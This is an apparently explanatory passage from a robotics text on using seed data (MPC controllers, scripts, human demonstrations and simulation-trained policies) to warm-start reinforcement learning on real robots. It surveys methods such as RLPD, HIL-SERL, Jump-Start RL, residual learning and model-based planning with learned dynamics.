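Even when data are collected on the real robot, errors in the controller's model affect what the data cover. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that an optimiser may favour actions that exploit a model error. For example, if the model overestimates a car's grip, the optimiser may plan to take every corner too fast. The log will then contain many skids and few clean corners. A critic can learn from these skids because they really happened, but a policy that copies the actions will skid too, and the car may be wrecked during data collection.

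A rough model can be enough for model-predictive control (MPC), as long as it keeps the robot out of serious trouble while it replans. *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models* (Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) presents a learning method for real robots that uses physics models, which may be highly simplified, to improve the policy. This supports the general point that rough models can be useful, but it doesn't test MPC as a source of seed data.

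### Relabelling the data with the learner's reward

The controller and the learner often score the same task differently. In the gripper example, the controller's penalty for its first step is 10² + 5² = 125. The learner might receive a reward of 1 when the gripper is within a millimetre of the socket and 0 otherwise. If the log stored −125 as the reward, the critic would train on it alongside online rewards of 0 and 1 and assign very low values to the demonstrated route.

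The remedy is to ignore the controller's score and compute the reward again from the recorded states and actions:

r = R(s, a, s′)

Here R is the learner's own reward function, and the first transition gets r = 0. Xing and colleagues compute the reward as each transition enters the replay buffer, so they can try several reward functions on one set of MPC trajectories without generating the data again.

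Relabelling works only if the log contains everything needed to compute R. The parking car's reward penalises abrupt changes of command, so its transitions must include the previous action. PAKT's reward comes from an image classifier that recognises a successful insertion, so relabelling a log for PAKT would require the camera images. The program must also recompute where episodes end. If an episode stops at success, the critic's target for the last transition is r, without the γQ(s′, a′) term.

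Actions may need conversion as well. The MPC controller for Xing and colleagues' four-legged robot outputs joint torques, while their learner outputs target joint positions. Suppose a joint controller turns a target q* into a torque by the rule τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d q̇, where q is the joint's angle, q̇ its speed and K_p and K_d are constants. The target that would have produced a recorded torque is then

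q* = q + (τ + K_d q̇)/K_p

This target can lie outside the range of the learner's actions. Trimming it would bring back the mismatch that PAKT avoids.

### Letting MPC fly during training

In *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015) used MPC to train a neural network to fly a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), without letting the partly trained network control the drone. They designed the method for real drones, which a crash can destroy.

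During training, the MPC controller receives the drone's exact position, which a motion-capture system could provide in a laboratory. The network gets 30 laser distance readings, speed and orientation, but not position. After each batch of MPC flights, supervised learning trains the network to choose the controller's actions from the network's sensor data. In the next batch, the controller's objective also penalises actions that the current network would be unlikely to choose, which keeps the demonstrations close to behaviour the network can reproduce. The controller's horizon is too short for planning a route around an obstacle, so a slower optimiser first computes a reference trajectory for it to track.

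Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that followed the precomputed trajectory without replanning. They tested both on a course with one cylinder and in a hallway, and deliberately gave the planners wrong models. When two rotors spun 8% off their commanded speed, the version without replanning crashed 46 times during training on the cylinder course and 76 times in the hallway. When they rounded every model parameter to one significant digit, that version crashed too often to finish. The MPC method never crashed during training in any of the eight combinations of course and model error.

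Safe training flights did not guarantee a safe network. When the model was accurate during training, the network trained on MPC flights stayed in the air for an average of 53 seconds in an endless forest of cylinders, compared with 57 seconds for the network trained without replanning. MPC helped the final network more when the model was wrong. With a drone 50 grams heavier than the model assumed, the network trained on MPC flights averaged 34 seconds, and the one trained without replanning averaged 11.

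This method lacks the online phase of a warm start, because the network never learns from its own flights. *PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) developed the idea further, again using MPC to supply the actions to imitate. *Sample Efficient Learning of Path Following and Obstacle Avoidance Behavior for Quadrotors* (2019) moved this kind of training to a real quadrotor and used a modified version of the supervising controller for exploration.

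### Searching for demonstrations in a simulator

A planner can also search for one successful trajectory without having to run in real time. *Jacta* (Brüdigam, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) does this for tasks such as righting a stool with two robot arms. Its planner grows a tree of simulated states from a single starting point. It repeatedly picks a promising state, tries an action there and adds the resulting state to the tree. Some actions are random, while others continue the previous movement, bring the robot closer to the object or push the object towards the goal.

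The planner ranks states by a detailed score that includes how close the robot is to the object and how easily it could move the object towards the goal, whereas the learner's reward is just 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. The demonstrations include actions as well as states, so they can go straight into a replay buffer. Some earlier planners for such tasks produced only sequences of states, which are difficult to use this way.

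A quarter of the trajectories Brüdigam and colleagues added to the buffer came from the planner. In simulation, the learner did better on all six tasks than one without demonstrations. Pretraining a policy to imitate the planner was unreliable and sometimes led to no progress. The planner's actions are partly random, which makes them poor examples to copy, but a critic can still learn from their outcomes.

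Three of the policies then ran on real robots without further training. The robots grasped a box in 25 of 27 trials and righted a stool in 19 of 25, but turned a large yoga ball in only 10 of 20. The simulator had treated the soft ball as perfectly rigid. These results show that planner data can help produce a usable policy in simulation. Neither the planner nor the learner collected training data on the physical robot, so the experiment gives no evidence about safety during real-world learning.

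### Scripts and simulation-trained policies

A script can produce data without solving an optimisation problem, as with the excavator's sine waves and the race car's predefined manoeuvres. A script can also reuse a person's skill. *HiFun* (2026) starts with a person's single demonstration using a robot arm and hand, and generates variations of the arm's path with a formula. A pretrained policy moves the fingers at the corresponding moments. The physical robot carries out the variations, so the recorded next states are real. The resulting transitions are used for pretraining and as seed data in the replay buffer.

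*PlayPolicy* (2026) replaces the script with a learned policy. People first use the robot to play with objects, without a specific task. A policy trained on that play then collects more data by itself, which the system uses to learn how objects respond to contact.

The guide can also be a policy trained in simulation, like the one that supplied the parking car's first 21 seconds of data. Such a policy takes little effort to run once trained, but it tends to fail where the simulator is least accurate. Xie, Qi and Sadigh (2026) report in *HandelBot* that transferred policies often fail at tasks that need millimetre precision, such as playing the piano with two robot hands. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) takes only a value function from the simulator and uses it to guide exploration on the robot. This method worked on five real manipulation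 tasks where the simulation-trained policy failed when used directly.

The table compares the four sources when they collect data on the physical robot.

| Guide controller | Main cost | Coverage | Model required | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | An operator's time for every demonstration | Varied, often with recoveries from mistakes, but limited to what the person can do with the interface | None | Pauses, late reactions, and actions or forces that the policy cannot reproduce |
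| Scripted controller | Writing the script and choosing safe ranges | Whatever the script varies; it may never reach the goal | None for simple motions | No response to unexpected events |
| MPC | Tuning the cost and computing a plan at every step | Concentrated near the planned routes, wider with varied starting states | Approximate dynamics, plus an estimate of the current state | Actions that exploit model errors or depend on information the learner lacks |
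| Simulation-trained policy | Building the simulator and training in it | Concentrated on the trained behaviour, even if the simulated training was broad | A full simulator | Failure where contact, friction or timing differs from the simulator |

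## How does the learner use the seed data?

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the robot has three possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward, given at the end. There are 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion, and a learner that acts at random needs about that many trials on average to see its first reward. At ten steps a second, this would take about 220 years of continuous motion. Failed trials barely help, because each one rules out only one sequence.

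One recording of a successful trial ends this search. The learner can train its critic on the recording, train its actor to copy it, or let the guide controller that produced it keep controlling the robot for part of each trial.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

The smallest change to an off-policy learner is to put the recording into its replay buffer. The critic then meets a reward in its first few batches, and the value spreads back along the recorded route as it did in Smart's corridor. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, did this with an actor-critic method called DDPG. Their version, DDPGfD (DDPG from demonstrations), works like this:

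1. The program loads the demonstrations into the buffer before training and never deletes them.
2. The actor drives the robot with some random noise added to its actions, and each new transition goes into the same buffer.
3. After every robot step, the program runs 40 updates on batches that favour informative transitions.

The third step gives transition i a priority

p_i = δ_i² + λ|∇_a Q|² + ε + ε_D

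and draws it with probability proportional to p_i^0.3. Here δ_i is the gap between the critic's estimate and its target when the transition last came up. The second term reflects how strongly the transition affects the actor. The constant ε keeps every transition in play, and ε_D is a bonus for demonstrations only. The small exponent softens the preference, so a priority 100 times higher makes a transition only about four times as likely to appear. The share of demonstrations in a batch adjusts itself as the critic learns.

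Vecerik and colleagues also made value spread faster from rewards back to earlier steps. Besides the usual one-step target, they used an n-step target, which adds up n recorded rewards and then the critic's estimate of later rewards. With n = 5, a reward at the end of a 25-step demonstration affects the value estimate at the start after five passes instead of 25.

In the hardware test of DDPGfD, a robot had to push a flexible plastic clip into a housing. A person guided one arm by hand while a second arm copied its motion and did the task, so the person's pushing did not affect the recorded contact forces. Collecting 100 demonstrations took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. In two runs, DDPGfD learned faster than DDPG without demonstrations, even though DDPG had a hand-designed reward for approaching the goal and DDPGfD was rewarded only for success. Two runs are too few to tell how large the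 advantage is.

### Equal sampling and a restrained critic

If the demonstrations share one buffer with the robot's own data, they become a smaller fraction of it as the robot practises. For example, 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each give 2,000 transitions. Once the robot has added 18,000 of its own, a uniform draw takes about a tenth of each batch from the demonstrations. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) keep two buffers and draw half of every batch from each. A batch of 256 transitions then includes 128 from the seed data, however long the robot has practised.

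Equal sampling alone was unreliable. On some of the harder simulated tasks, the critic overestimated the value of actions unlike any in the data, and its estimates grew without limit. The method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), therefore adds three things to equal sampling.

The first is layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a hidden layer in the critic to a fixed overall size. The critic's estimate is a weighted sum of these outputs, so, up to a constant,

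|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

where w is the vector of final weights. The bound holds even for actions far from anything in the data. Hedger's cap on value estimates had a similar purpose, but this bound moves as the weights change. It doesn't force the actor to stay near the demonstrations, so the robot can still discover better actions.

RLPD also trains multiple critics (ten by default) and computes each target from one or two picked at random. It runs many updates per robot step to learn more from the same data.

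Ball and colleagues tested all this only in simulation. The clearest result came from tasks with a simulated hand, where they cut the seed data to 22 human demonstrations. RLPD still beat the best earlier method, which had the full dataset, but made no progress on any of the tasks when layer normalisation was removed. They also compared equal sampling with putting all the data in one buffer. When the seed data were plentiful but mediocre, the single buffer helped early on but limited later improvement, probably because the batches contained too little of the learner's own recent experience.

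### SERL and HIL-SERL on real arms

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied RLPD to a real robot arm that learned from camera images. An operator recorded 20 demonstrations per task with a 3D mouse. Training then took 20 minutes for plugging a connector into a circuit board and 31 minutes for pressing a cable into a clip, including computation, resets and planned stops. Learning to move an object from one bin to another took 105 minutes, but that includes training a second policy to put the object back so that nobody had to reset the scene.

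The final policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained imitation policies on 100 demonstrations, roughly as much data as the reinforcement learner had collected. The reinforcement learner succeeded ten times as often as the imitation policies on the circuit board, five times as often with the cable and 1.7 times as often with the bins. Researchers at the University of Washington then used the software on their own arm. Starting from 20 demonstrations, the arm took 19 minutes to learn to insert a peg and succeeded in all 100 trials.

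These results are strong evidence that practice adds a great deal to imitation. They don't measure how much the demonstrations contributed, because Luo and colleagues report no run that started without demonstrations. The low-level controller also limited contact forces throughout, so gentle contact during training would not show that the demonstrations made exploration gentle.

HIL-SERL, the method that trained the dashboard-installing arms, adds human corrections during the online phase. An operator watches the robot and takes over with the 3D mouse when the robot needs help. Each correction starts from a state that the learner's policy has reached and that the original recordings may not cover.

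*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* reports near-perfect success on almost all its tasks after one to two and a half hours of training, with 20 to 30 demonstrations per task. The tasks included fitting a timing belt with two arms and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. On average, the robots succeeded about twice as often as with imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast.

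That comparison isolates what reinforcement learning added to a given amount of human help. It cannot separate the value of the initial demonstrations from that of the corrections, because both sides had demonstrations and corrections. The researchers describe corrections as crucial for the harder tasks, so a trained person must stay with the robot for at least part of the run. This approach is still common. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts from 20 successful demonstrations per task, adds corrections with a 3D mouse and uses HIL-SERL as a baseline.

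### Copying first and improving later

The actor can also learn directly from the demonstrations through behaviour cloning. If a cloned policy for the 20-step task chooses the right action nine times out of ten, it completes the whole sequence in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its trials. That is too unreliable to deploy, but the policy is a good starting point for reinforcement learning because it earns a reward about once every eight trials.

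This skill is hard to keep. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, gave a moderately good actor a new, untrained critic, and the actor's performance fell as soon as it began to follow the critic's estimates. Two older methods preserve the demonstrated behaviour in different ways.

DAPG (demonstration-augmented policy gradient), which Rajeswaran and colleagues developed for a simulated robot hand, starts with behaviour cloning and then keeps an imitation term in every update:

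actor update = (direction that raises reward) + w × (direction that raises the probability of demonstrated actions)

The weight w shrinks during training, so the update depends increasingly on the reward. DAPG's main drawback on a physical robot is that the reward part of the update is on-policy, so each update needs fresh data.

AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic), by Nair and colleagues, is an off-policy method that trains the actor to copy actions from the buffer, weighting each one by exp(A/λ). The advantage A is Q(s, a) minus the average value of the state, and λ sets how selective the copying is. With λ = 1, an action whose advantage is 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one whose advantage is −1. The actor can therefore learn from a mixture of good and bad actions, provided the critic ranks them correctly.

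A learner that copies the data in this way can still get stuck. Uchendu and colleagues ran AWAC on six simulated maze tasks, each with a million recorded transitions followed by a million online steps. It scored about 94 out of 100 on the easiest task and zero on the four in larger mazes. Newer methods, including some that run on hardware, still use imitation terms as one component.

### Letting the guide drive part of the way

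Jump-Start RL, Uchendu and colleagues' method, needs a guide controller it can still run, such as a cloned policy or a script. It doesn't need the data used to train that controller.

1. The guide controls the first h steps of a trial, and the learner controls the rest.
2. The learner updates from the resulting trajectory.
3. When the combination performs well enough, h shrinks and the learner takes over earlier.
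4. Training continues in this way until the learner controls the whole trial.

In the 20-step task, h starts at 19, so the guide brings the robot to the last step, and the learner needs at most three trials to find the action that earns the reward. Then h drops to 18, and the learner tries the three actions available at step 19, following each with the final action it has already found. Each of the 20 stages takes at most three trials, so the whole curriculum takes at most 60 trials. At two seconds per trial, the robot moves for at most two minutes, instead of 220 years.

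This calculation assumes that the task is deterministic, that the guide always reaches the right state, and that the learner remembers what worked. If the guide reached the right state in only one trial out of four, the learner would need roughly four times as many trials. If the right action sometimes failed by chance, the learner would have to try each action repeatedly. A guide that is always correct has already solved the task, so the figure of 60 trials applies when learning is least needed.

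The theory replaces the perfect guide with a weaker condition. Let d_h^π(s) be the probability that policy π is in state s at step h. Write π* for the best policy and π^g for the guide. Jump-Start RL requires a finite number C such that

d_h^{π*}(s) / d_h^{π^g}(s) ≤ C

for every state and step. (For large problems, s can be a set of features that contains everything relevant to choosing actions.) If the best policy is in some state at step 10 in 40% of trials and the guide in only 10%, the ratio is 4. If the guide never gets there, no finite C exists and the guarantee disappears. The guide does not have to choose the right action once it arrives, so it can satisfy the condition and still perform badly.

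Under this condition, Uchendu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method ends up within a constant multiple of

C H^{5/2} S^{1/2} A / T^{1/2}

of the best possible return, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the amount of data. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and so does compensating for a guide whose C is twice as large. Without a guide, a learner that explores by occasionally acting at random can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with H. More sophisticated exploration methods avoid this by keeping track of uncertainty, but they are hard to combine with large neural networks.

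A replay buffer needs a different kind of coverage, because the critic learns from recorded actions as well as recorded states. Uchendu and colleagues point out that standard theory for purely offline learning requires the data to include the good state-action pairs. Song and colleagues' theory of Hybrid RL (2023), which covers learners that train on recorded and online data together, requires the recorded data to cover at least one good policy and places a technical limit on the task's complexity. Online practice can then expose mistaken estimates elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng's theorem relied on much the same idea, with a dynamics model in place of a critic. Ball and colleagues cite the Hybrid RL analysis as theoretical support for balanced sampling. Neither theory limits the number of collisions during training.

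The reported tests of Jump-Start RL were all in simulation. In one, an arm had to pick a particular object out of a group using camera images, and 2,000 demonstrations were available. The same learner succeeded 52% of the time when a guide policy helped control the arm during training, and 15% when the demonstrations were only added to its replay buffer, though the second figure varied widely across three runs. When the arm could pick any object, both methods succeeded about 92% of the time.

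With h chosen at random for each trial, the learner improved more slowly at first but eventually performed about as well as it did when h shrank step by step. The curriculum therefore explains only part of the benefit, much of which seems to come from starting the learner in useful states.

### Letting the critic choose between two actions

Jump-Start RL hands over at a fixed moment in each trial. Imitation Bootstrapped RL (IBRL), by Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), makes the choice again at every step. A cloned policy proposes one action, the learner's actor proposes another, and the robot carries out the one with the higher Q. The critic's target uses the same choice:

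y = r + γ max{Q(s′, a′_clone), Q(s′, a′_actor)}

The cloned policy influences both the robot's motion and the values the critic learns. But the critic starts from random weights, so it may value a sensible cloned action at 0.4 and a wild alternative at 0.7, in which case the robot carries out the wild one. IBRL depends on demonstrations in the buffer to correct such estimates.

*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* introduces Q2RL, which extracts an initial critic from the cloned policy itself. The derivation assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often, so that the cloned policy's probabilities have the form π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a))/Z(s), where Z makes them add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

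log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − log Z(s)

Averaging both sides over the policy's actions turns the left side into −H(s), where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The right side becomes V(s) − log Z(s), where V is the average value of the state. Subtracting one equation from the other removes Z:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) + H(s)

The program runs the cloned policy for a few episodes to estimate V and calculates the other two terms from the policy itself. If V is 0.5 and the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.64. The likely action gets a value of 0.92 and the others get −1.16 each. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, true returns cannot be negative, so it is safer to treat these numbers as a ranking of actions than as accurate predictions.

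Q2RL keeps one copy of this critic fixed and trains another. The fixed copy scores the cloned action, the trained copy scores the learner's action, and Q2RL chooses the action with the higher score. Errors that arise during training therefore can't lower the score of a good cloned action, but Q2RL can still choose a bad learner's action if the trained copy overestimates it.

The hardware tests used a robot arm, cloned policies trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations, and up to two and a half hours of online training. In 20 trials per method, Q2RL inserted a peg every time, 1.4 times the cloned policy's success rate. Its success rate was 3.75 times the cloned policy's on a pipe assembly task, and twice the cloned policy's on a sorting task whose layout had changed since the demonstrations. IBRL matched Q2RL on the peg task, but failed completely when the researchers left the demonstrations out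 of its buffer. It failed on the other two tasks even with the demonstrations included.

IBRL may be better than these results suggest. The Q2RL researchers could not reproduce the original IBRL paper's success on a simulated task with images, and suspected that its specialised image-processing network explained the original result. Q2RL also used an extra imitation loss, so the hardware comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new critic. In simulation, a randomly initialised critic performed about as well as the extracted one once the learner could choose between two actions. The researchers kept the extracted critic mainly because it makes the robot's early actions more like the cloned policy's.

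### Learning a correction

In residual learning, the robot always uses the guide's action and the learner only adjusts it:

a = a_base + a_residual

Silver and colleagues named the method in *Residual Policy Learning* (2018). If the base controller commands a movement of 5 millimetres and the program limits the learner's correction to 1 millimetre, the robot moves between 4 and 6 millimetres. The learner therefore searches a small range around a reasonable action instead of the arm's whole range, but it can't correct the base controller when the arm needs to move the other way.

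In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a version of this approach, called ResFiT, on a wheeled humanoid with two arms and two five-fingered hands.

1. Behaviour cloning trains a base policy on demonstrations. The program then freezes it.
2. The robot runs the base policy with small random changes to its actions, which gives the critic its first examples of what nearby actions do.
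3. A small actor receives the robot's observations and the base action, and outputs a correction.
4. The critic scores the sum of the two. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations, as in RLPD.

The base policy predicts a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, because this makes imitation more reliable. Each action consists of 29 numbers and a chunk contains 870, which is far too many for a learner to explore efficiently. The correction applies to one step at a time, so it has only 29 numbers.

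On the real robot, the base policy had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations to move four kinds of object. It did worst on a small woolly ball, which it put into a container in only 14% of trials. After 134 practice episodes, about 15 minutes of motion, the success rate was 64%. On a harder task, handing a soft package from one hand to the other and then putting it down, 343 episodes and 76 minutes raised the success rate from 23% to 64%.

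Ankile and colleagues tested the base policy and the new policy from matching starting positions, and the evaluator didn't know which was which, so the improvement is convincing. But on hardware they compared the new policy only with the base policy. They didn't train the humanoid without a base policy, or spend the same 76 minutes recording more demonstrations. In simulation, they compared the method with a similar learner that had the same demonstrations but no base policy. Both mastered a simple one-armed task, but on the harder two-handed tasks the learner without a base policy either failed or took longer.

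The policies trained without a base also became faster and more aggressive, in ways the researchers considered unsuitable for a real robot. They acknowledge that the restriction prevents ResFiT from finding a fundamentally different strategy. A person had to reset the scene and judge success after each episode, and the robot had separate force limits and collision checks.

### Starting from a large pretrained policy

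Until recently, the base policy usually came from demonstrations of the task the robot was learning. It can now also come from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers train a VLA on demonstrations of many tasks, so it may be able to attempt a new one immediately, though seldom reliably.

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with several of the methods above. If the VLA rarely succeeds at the new task, an operator records demonstrations, and supervised training on them raises its success rate to around 40% or more. These demonstrations also go into the replay buffer. During practice, the VLA proposes several action chunks, and a small network adds a limited correction to each. The critic then picks the best of the original and corrected chunks. The correction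 network learns from reward, while the VLA continues to learn by imitation. An operator can override any action with a 3D mouse.

The real robot arm learned eight tasks, including flipping a plastic egg with a spatula, potting a pool ball and plugging in a string of lights. Each final policy succeeded in all 30 trials after an average of 19 minutes of online robot data. Thirty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Supervised training alone averaged 20.5 successes out of 30, and continued imitation with human corrections but no rewards averaged 22.1.

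HIL-SERL, which didn't use the VLA, averaged 5.5 out of 30 on the four tasks where it was tested by Dong and colleagues. With extra training, it reached 27 on picking up a cube and 13 on the pool shot. Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difference to starting positions, which varied more than in HIL-SERL's original tests. Their system also used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the pretrained model's contribution. Operators intervened often at first and hardly at all by the end, and they reset some tasks by hand. The 19 minutes of robot data therefore leave out much of the human work.

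A large model also takes time to compute each action, and the pool ball or the egg may move in the meantime. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extends EXPO-FT by including this delay in training.

Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, provide some of the evidence that EXPO-FT lacks about which parts matter. They freeze the VLA after training it on one to ten hours of demonstrations per task, and compress its internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers. A small actor receives these numbers along with the VLA's proposed chunk ã, and learns to minimise

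−Q(s, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

The first term favours actions with high estimated value, and the second penalises departures from the proposal. On two arms that had to plug in an Ethernet cable, removing the penalty hurt performance more than any other single change. Replacing the VLA's representation with that of an ordinary image-recognition network halved the number of successful insertions per minute. So the pretrained model's proposed actions and its representation of the scene both helped.

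Although the robot stayed near the VLA's proposal, half of the final policy's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. When a connector caught on the edge of the port, the robot pressed and wiggled it into place, which no demonstrator had done. When Xu and colleagues removed the VLA's proposal from the actor's input, the actor eventually performed just as well but failed far more often while learning.

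## How does seed data help a robot that plans with a learned model?

RLPD, ResFiT and similar methods use seed data to learn which actions are good. A dynamics model instead learns what happens after each action, so even a failed attempt or a recording of a different task is useful. Learning with a model repeats four steps:

1. The program fits a function f to the seed data, so that s′ ≈ f(s, a) for each recorded transition.
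2. It uses f to choose actions. Either MPC plans afresh at every control step, or an actor trains on imaginary trajectories that f generates.
3. The robot acts, and the program records what really happens.
4. The new transitions join the seed data, the program refits f, and the loop returns to step 2.

To predict several steps ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into f, so errors can grow. If an error of 1 millimetre grows by 5% per step, it reaches about 1.6 millimetres after 10 steps and 130 millimetres after 100. Short plans avoid this growth but miss later consequences. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues, 2017) reports both effects in simulation. Very short plans worked badly, and for one robot long plans did too.

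### Why planning exposes the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 unfamiliar plans that would each earn a return of 5, and the model's predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 8.2, so the planner will choose that plan over a familiar one that would earn 7 and that the model predicts correctly. With only ten unfamiliar plans, the highest prediction would be about 6.5, and the planner would choose the familiar plan. A more thorough search can therefore produce worse behaviour, because it is more likely to find a plan whose return the model overestimates.

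A critic can overrate unfamiliar actions in the same way, but a planner also depends on predictions of motion and reward, which can be wrong too. The loop corrects these mistakes because the robot tries the overrated plan and records the worse-than-predicted result. Abbeel and Ng's theorem relied on this correction, but on a real robot, trying the plan may cause a collision.

Seed data is especially important for a robot that plans with a learned model, because gaps in the data can affect its first movement. The planner has no separate source of sensible actions unless someone adds one, whereas a cloned policy can control a robot tolerably well while its critic is still poor.

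### Measuring doubt with several models

A common remedy is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where they have data and differ elsewhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) combined such an ensemble with planning in a method called PETS. Each network predicts a range of possible next states instead of a single one. PETS samples from that range and predicts onwards from each sample, so one action sequence yields many possible futures (*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2020). On a simulated running task, PETS needed an eighth of the data that a standard off-policy method used.

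The planner can also subtract a penalty for disagreement:

score = (mean predicted return) − λ × (standard deviation of the predictions)

Suppose five models predict the returns of two plans for a car. Plan A takes a corner at a speed the driver often used, and plan B takes it much faster.

| Plan | Five predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8, 7.0, 7.1, 6.9, 7.2 | 7.0 | 0.14 | 6.86 |
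| B | 12, 4, 9, 6, 14 | 9.0 | 3.69 | 5.31 |

B has the higher mean, but the penalty reverses the choice. With λ = 0.5, A scores 6.93 and B scores 7.16, so B wins again. A person has to choose λ, and a large value stops the robot from trying actions that would improve the model.

The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. If all five learned from driving on a dry track and the state doesn't include moisture, they will all predict dry-track grip on a wet corner.

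### Starting from random actions

Nagabandi and colleagues first collected data by having simulated walking and swimming robots take random actions. A four-legged robot called the ant made 700 random runs of 1,000 steps each, just under four hours of simulated motion. An MPC planner then used a model trained on these runs to choose among thousands of random action sequences at each step. This let the ant follow paths it had never travelled, without retraining.

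For tasks that rewarded running forwards, the researchers also collected data while the planner was choosing the actions. They drew 90% of each training batch from those planned runs and 10% from the random ones. More random data improved the robot's initial performance but made little difference to its final performance.

Physical robots, unlike simulated ones, can need repairs. *Model-based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics* (Nagabandi and Kahn, 2017), a follow-up on hardware, reported that a small six-legged robot learned to run and follow paths from 17 minutes of real experience. That robot is a forgiving case because it is low and stable. A drone that takes random actions falls, so its data consist mostly of falling.

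### Starting from human driving

Williams, Wagener and colleagues (2017), in *Information theoretic MPC for model-based reinforcement learning*, used a person's driving to train a neural model for a real rally-style car, one-fifth of full size, on an oval dirt track. A workshop version of the paper, *Information Theoretic MPC Using Neural Network Dynamics*, describes the data in detail. There were about 30 minutes of driving at 4 to 10 metres per second. The driver spent six minutes on each of five styles, half of it in each direction around the track:

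- ordinary driving at low speed
- zigzags at low speed
- hard acceleration on the straights, then braking before the turn
- deliberate sliding
- laps as fast as possible

The recordings therefore contained plenty of examples of tyres losing their grip, which laps by a careful driver would have lacked.

The planner used the model forty times a second to simulate 1,200 versions of the next two and a half seconds. The researchers supplied a map of the track and a cost that penalised leaving it, missing the target speed and sliding at too large an angle. The model therefore only had to learn how the car moves from the driving data, which didn't need to include a good line around the track.

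The car's best lap took 9.93 seconds with a target speed of 10 metres per second, and 9.36 seconds with a target of 13. Adding the car's own laps to the data and retraining made no noticeable difference. Williams and colleagues suggest that the half hour of seed data already covered what the model needed because the driver had performed varied manoeuvres.

The faster laps also show that penalizing a behavior does not guarantee that the car will avoid it. The planner's cost function penalized sliding at more than about 21 degrees, yet the car reached almost 49 degrees at the highest target speed. The researchers did not train the car with any other kind of seed data, so the benefit of the five driving styles remains a plausible guess.

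Their simulations did compare learning with and without seed data. Without it, a simulated quadrotor repeatedly crashed into the ground and made no progress. The researchers then gave it data from 30 minutes of flight by an MPC controller that had an exact model and followed a moving target through empty space. With a medium-sized network, the quadrotor could immediately fly through a field of obstacles; with a smaller or larger network, it needed one more round of data. The planner needed only a new cost function for this task, whereas a policy cloned from the seed flights would have had no training data with obstacles.

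A simpler task, swinging up a pole on a cart, could be learned without seed data but took more rounds. Demonstrations helped there too, although they mainly showed the pole upright. The first few trials still led into unfamiliar states.

The planner had driven the car several hundred kilometres with various dynamics models by 2018, according to *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018).

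### Starting from a few demonstrations

The rally car's state is a few positions and speeds. A robot that uses cameras needs a larger model, often called a world model, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how that list will change. The model also predicts rewards, and a critic estimates the rewards that will come after a short plan ends.

Hansen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *MoDem*, trained such a model in simulation with only five demonstrations per task. Simply adding the demonstrations to the replay buffer worked poorly, because the robot still began with random actions and its own data soon outnumbered the demonstrations. Cloning a policy first was not enough either, because the untrained model and critic could quickly ruin it. MoDem therefore adds a step between cloning and planning:

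1. Behaviour cloning trains a policy and an image encoder on the demonstrations.
2. The cloned policy acts with some random noise, and the program trains the world model and critic on the results together with the demonstrations.
3. The planner takes over and learning continues. Demonstrations make up a large but shrinking share of the training data.

The noisy attempts in the second step give the model data on what happens around the demonstrated route, including failures. After 100,000 online steps, MoDem's success rates were 38 to 50 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier methods' rates.

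It did much worse on a real arm. *MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on pushing a block up a slope, and the arm pressed so hard on the slope that it triggered a safety fault within two episodes, despite fixed limits on speed, acceleration and torque. The planner was sampling actions from the arm's whole range, while the model and critic had been trained only on actions close to the demonstrations. Consecutive commands could also differ widely, which made the arm jerk.

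MoDem-V2 makes three changes to the planner:

- **Policy centring.** The planner considers actions that the learned policy proposes instead of sampling the whole range.
- **Gradual handover.** At first, all actions come from the cloned policy. The probability of using a multi-step plan then rises steadily from 0 to 1, usually over 100,000 steps.
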